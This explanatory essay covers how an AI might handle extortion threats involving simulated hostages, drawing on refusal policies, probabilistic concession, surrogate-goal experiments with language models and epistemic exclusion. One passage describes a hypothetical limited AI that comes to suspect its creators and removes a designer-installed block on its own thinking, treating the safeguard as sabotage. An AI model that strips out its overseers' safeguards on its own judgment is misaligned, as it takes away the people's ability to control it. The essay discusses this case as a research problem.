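A threat-refusing policy is a rule against giving in to threats, adopted to remove the incentive to make them. The table gives invented payoffs for an AI and a threatener who holds simulated hostages. The AI counts the hostages' suffering in full.

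| | The AI gives in to threats | The AI refuses threats |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | AI −10, threatener +10 | AI −100, threatener −1 |
| No threat | AI 0, threatener 0 | AI 0, threatener 0 |

An AI that decides only after the threat arrives compares −10 with −100 and gives in. The threatener foresees this, makes the threat and gains 10. If the threatener can see that the AI has a settled policy of refusing, the threatener would lose 1 by making a threat and gain nothing. It therefore makes no threat, and the AI loses nothing.

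Refusing only deters a threatener who predicts well. If the threatener thinks the AI will give in with probability *p*, it expects to gain 10*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. A threatener who is 90 percent sure the AI will refuse will therefore still try. So will one who committed itself to the threat before learning anything about the AI. In both cases the AI refuses and loses 100, when it would have lost 10 by giving in.

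Let *m* be the number of threats that threateners carry out against a refusing AI for every threat that a compliant AI would receive. As before, Nh is the total harm to the victims and L is the AI's loss from giving in. Judged in advance, refusing is the better policy when

> *m*Nh < L

In the table, *m* has to be below 0.1. For Thud's aliens, with torture 100 times worse than death, *m* has to be below one in 10,000. This is the same as the threshold for δ because *m* replaces δ in the formula. But a designer can't choose *m* as they can δ, because *m* depends on how threateners behave.

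The threatener also needs a way to commit itself, since carrying out a threat after a refusal gains it nothing. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, found that a threatener who can't commit itself, and who would lose by carrying out the threat, can't extract money from the victim. Their model assumes that the threatener can carry out the threat only once. A threatener with many targets might carry out a threat to protect its reputation. Targets can commit themselves too, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a target publicly announce that it will never give in, so that it would lose credibility if it did.

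Refusal can also work against location threats. If Dave would refuse the boxed AI wherever he was, his copies would refuse too, and an AI that predicted this would gain nothing by creating them. One commenter described this approach as deciding as though someone who knows you completely is simulating you. If the AI wrongly predicts that Dave would give in, though, he may be one of the copies.

An AI that cares about the victims still has strong reason to help them after it refuses. Readers of the Thud story suggested hacking the spheres, or going to war with the aliens to stop them from doing the same to anyone else.

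### Telling blackmail from trade

Yudkowsky's answer to the boxed AI was to ignore all blackmail but accept trades that benefit both sides. He thought this was obviously correct but wasn't sure how to derive it. The derivation relied on unfinished parts of timeless and updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses roughly as if it were picking a policy before learning its situation. Years later, a commenter on Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recalled hearing Yudkowsky say at a party that deriving such results formally was still an open problem.

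Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, worried that a friendly AI would be at a disadvantage even if it reasoned well, because a hostile AI can push the friendly one's utility much further below its baseline than the friendly AI can push the hostile one's. Dai compared this to a standoff in which one side holds 100 hostages and the other holds one. He said it would be a great result if the imbalance didn't matter, but that anyone who believed this had a large burden of proof. His opponent doubted that the number of hostages measures bargaining strength.

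They also disagreed about the baseline. Dai proposed the outcome in which each side goes about its own business without trying to influence the other. A friendly AI's baseline would then include the number of paperclips it would make if the other side had no interest in them. He admitted he hadn't worked out whether this could be defined rigorously. His opponent saw no reason to prefer this imaginary situation to any other, and thought treating inaction as the default was a human habit. An agent that could make 1,000 paperclips might offer to make 100, and the other side could describe this as a threat to withhold 900.

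Yudkowsky's rule needs an answer to this objection, because an AI without a baseline can't tell which proposals to ignore. One of Samin's commenters suggested looking at the threatener's own interests. A lender who says "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" is not making a threat, because the lender would want the house back anyway if the borrower stopped paying. A borrower who ignored the warning would become homeless. Samin agreed, as long as nobody had given the lender that preference in order to extract payments.

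This test handles most hostage threats easily, since few agents gain anything from torture itself. It is harder to apply when harming the victims saves money. A company that says it will delete a million uploads unless the AI pays their electricity bill may be unable to afford the electricity. If the AI mistook this for blackmail and refused, a million people would die whom it could have saved. But if the AI pays whenever deletion would save the host money, other companies have a reason to take in uploads and then claim they can't afford to run them.

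### Giving in some of the time

Samin proposes a softer policy, based on an idea from Yudkowsky's fiction. In a game where two players divide $10, one proposes a split, and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. A player offered $4 instead of a fair $5 should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, so it gets slightly less than $5 on average and would do better by offering a fair split.

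Samin applies the same method to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average. Against an opponent who has committed to driving straight, Samin would swerve 97 percent of the time. The opponent then gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, less than the 2 from the coin toss, and the cars crash only 3 percent of the time.

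Swerving so often is safe because a crash is very bad for the opponent, but a threatener may lose almost nothing by torturing simulated people. With the payoffs in the first table, threats stay unprofitable only if the AI gives in less than one time in 11. In the earlier example of a $1 billion ransom and an attempt that costs $10,000, the limit is about one time in 100,000. So when a threatener loses very little by harming simulated hostages, the softer policy is nearly the same as always refusing.

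Samin would give in with the same probability to an opponent whose behavior is as fixed as a stone's, but would never give in to an opponent whose payoffs are unknown. A commenter objected that any driver would swerve to avoid a boulder, so threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that the driver should swerve for natural boulders but not for those someone made to influence the driver, which requires the driver to know where each boulder came from.

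### Threateners who also refuse to budge

Another commenter on Samin's post pointed out that the target and the threatener face much the same problem. Each wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, so that the other has to adapt, whether that means the threatener leaving the target alone or the target giving in.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, develops this point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) by criticizing the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. Following this advice solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents do the same, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. The second assumption is doubtful because you are deliberately not responding to theirs. Even if both sides accept the same decision theory,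 they may model the situation differently or start with different beliefs about whom they will meet.

Very intelligent agents could still end up in conflict, even though it leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, because a strategy can be the best choice before an agent knows whom it faces and still end in disaster. A threatener who expects most targets to give in may reasonably commit to carrying out its threats, and a target who expects most threateners to back down may reasonably commit to refusing. If these two meet, the hostages suffer. A target who thinks many threateners have already committed may therefore do better by sometimes giving in. With the payoffs in the first table, if 20 percent of threateners would carry out their threats whatever the AI did, the AI would lose 20 on average by always refusing and 10 by always giving in. DiGiovanni nevertheless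 expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

Refusing alone may also backfire when a threatener has many targets. *Blackmail, continued* gives the example of American prosecutors who pile up charges so that defendants will accept a plea bargain. To keep the threat believable, they occasionally need someone to reject the deal and receive an enormous sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that he will reject any deal may be the one they choose. If every defendant refused, the threats would stop working. Similarly, if an AI refuses while other AIs and governments still give in, threateners could torture its hostages as a warning to the rest.

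*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) shows how a delay can cause the same kind of conflict. Two AIs each build a successor that must demand 60 percent of some resource, and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late. Each could have promised to back down if it discovered that their commitments were incompatible, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more. A policy of never giving in to threats and a policy of always carrying them out can conflict in this way.

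### Giving threateners a harmless target

The agenda recommends safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side better off whatever its original strategy was. One example is the surrogate goal described earlier, a harmless extra target for threats. The AI has to care about this target as much as, or slightly more than, whatever the threatener would otherwise attack.

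Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried this with language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, and a threat to burn the same amount of money. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both. Telling the model to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into an ordinary threat, and answers the translation in a fresh context. The fresh context hides the original threat, because a model that knows it is harmless might be less willing to give in.

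The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and the scenarios only let models choose whether to give in. The results show that models can be trained to behave this way, but not that a real threatener would trust them to.

A similar goal for simulated hostages might make an AI dislike a threatener running pointless calculations as much as it dislikes the threatener using the same computers for torture. The threatener could then threaten to run the pointless calculations instead. If the AI refused and the threatener carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. The AI would still give in as often as before, so the threatener would keep its leverage, whereas the harm discount reduces that leverage without protecting the hostages. The designer would also have to confine the new goal to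 threats, or the AI might spend its time shutting down computers that run pointless calculations for other reasons.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal, unlike a commitment never to give in, doesn't harm the threatener, so the threatener has less reason to resist it. The designer also doesn't have to assess each side's bargaining position, as they would to decide how much to offer a threatener for leaving the AI alone. But the threatener may think the new goal is a ruse, and a sadist would still prefer torture.

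### An AI that doesn't think about distant superintelligences

Yudkowsky suggested that most AIs avoid threats from distant superintelligences by not thinking about those superintelligences at all. If an AI never imagines what such a being wants, the being has little to gain by simulating the AI. Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* describes the general idea as a limit that keeps an AI from modeling some part of reality, or allows only a crude model. Ideally, the AI would not want to remove the limit.

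This is difficult because most facts are connected to many others. An AI that had to predict everything in the world except the contents of your basement would probably build something equivalent to a model of your basement. A mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime could not multiply 3 by 111 without finding out. According to Arbital, nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that an AI would keep as it modified itself. A partial exclusion might be enough, though, since designers only need to prevent certain practical harms.

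*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that even an AI built for one small task would remove a block on thinking about distant superintelligences. In its example, the AI reads a science fiction story about a mysterious bandit whose signals may come from outside Earth. It starts to wonder whether its own creators are who they seem to be, and notices that it can't think clearly about distant superintelligences. Aliens who had already taken control of the AI might have installed the block while posing as humanity, so the AI feels obliged to remove it, even though it looks like a well-meant safeguard. The essay favors giving the AI good defenses against such manipulation, a "logical immune system", but concedes that it has no method for building one.

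That admission makes it hard to accept the title's claim about which approach is harder. Still, the example identifies a problem for any AI that can inspect and modify itself, because a safeguard it isn't allowed to examine looks much like sabotage. Even if the exclusion worked perfectly, it would protect the AI only from threateners it has to imagine. But Thud's aliens landed on Earth and sent videos, and an AI that couldn't think about them would also be unable to rescue anyone from the spheres.

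### Uncertainty about what matters

Refusal and exclusion both leave open how much simulated suffering matters. Wei Dai has argued that this uncertainty greatly increases the range of threats that might work on him. His example is negative utilitarianism, which holds that reducing suffering takes priority over creating happiness. If he knew this view was wrong and total utilitarianism was right, he could respond to a threat to torture simulated people by keeping the resources the threatener demanded and using them to create enough happy people to outweigh the torture.

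Suppose a threatener will torture a million people unless an AI hands over resources, which the AI could otherwise use to support just enough happy people to balance the torture. An AI certain of total utilitarianism would see no net loss in refusing. But if it gave 10 percent credence to the view that happiness can never make up for torture, and averaged over the two views, refusing would by its reckoning be as bad as torturing 100,000 people. A threatener can therefore look for whichever moral view makes the AI most vulnerable, even if the AI thinks that view is probably wrong.

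Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had argued that the main difficulty with threats was discouraging them without suffering too many of them. He didn't think ignorance of values was the main difficulty, because the target already knows that it doesn't want the threat carried out. Shah accepted Dai's example as a fair point and agreed that full knowledge of human values could prevent some serious risks that would remain if an AI only tried to do what its operators wanted. But he expected AIs to be as good at philosophy as people are. He also thought that settling whether to care about simulations would be far easier than working out which simulations of oneself exist, who runs them and what they want. Dai found this plausible but wasn't confident enough in it to stop worrying.

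A harm discount avoids the problem by deciding in advance how much simulated harm counts, but that decision may be wrong. An AI that refuses threats can recognize blackmail while remaining uncertain about simulated suffering. But that uncertainty means it can't determine how large Nh is, so it may not know whether refusing is worth the risk to the victims.

### Combining refusal with a discount

A designer could use both defenses. By the AI's own values, refusing is then the better policy when

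> *m*δNh < L

For Thud's aliens, *m* × δ has to be below one in 10,000. If refusal prevented 99 threats in 100, a δ of 0.005 would be enough. Without refusal, the discount would have to be about 50 times stronger. The milder discount would also do less damage when simulated people needed help for reasons unrelated to threats. Only a lower *m* reduces the number of people tortured, because a lower δ just makes the AI care less about them.

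| Approach | What the AI needs to know | Cost when a threatener carries out a threat | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Which harms are simulated, or how simulated its own world is | The victims suffer, but the AI counts little of it | Threateners add victims or use physical ones, and the AI neglects simulated people in ordinary danger |
| Refusal | Whether a proposal is a threat or a trade, and how threateners respond to refusal | The victims suffer, and the AI counts all of it | Threateners predict badly or commit first, or the AI mistakes a trade for a threat |
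| Not reasoning about the threat | Nothing about the threatener, but its designers must specify what to exclude | The victims suffer, and the AI may never find out | The threatener makes contact, or the AI works around the block |
| Discount plus refusal | Which harms are simulated, and which proposals are threats | The victims suffer, and the AI counts part of it | Committed threateners use physical hostages, and some neglect of simulated people remains |
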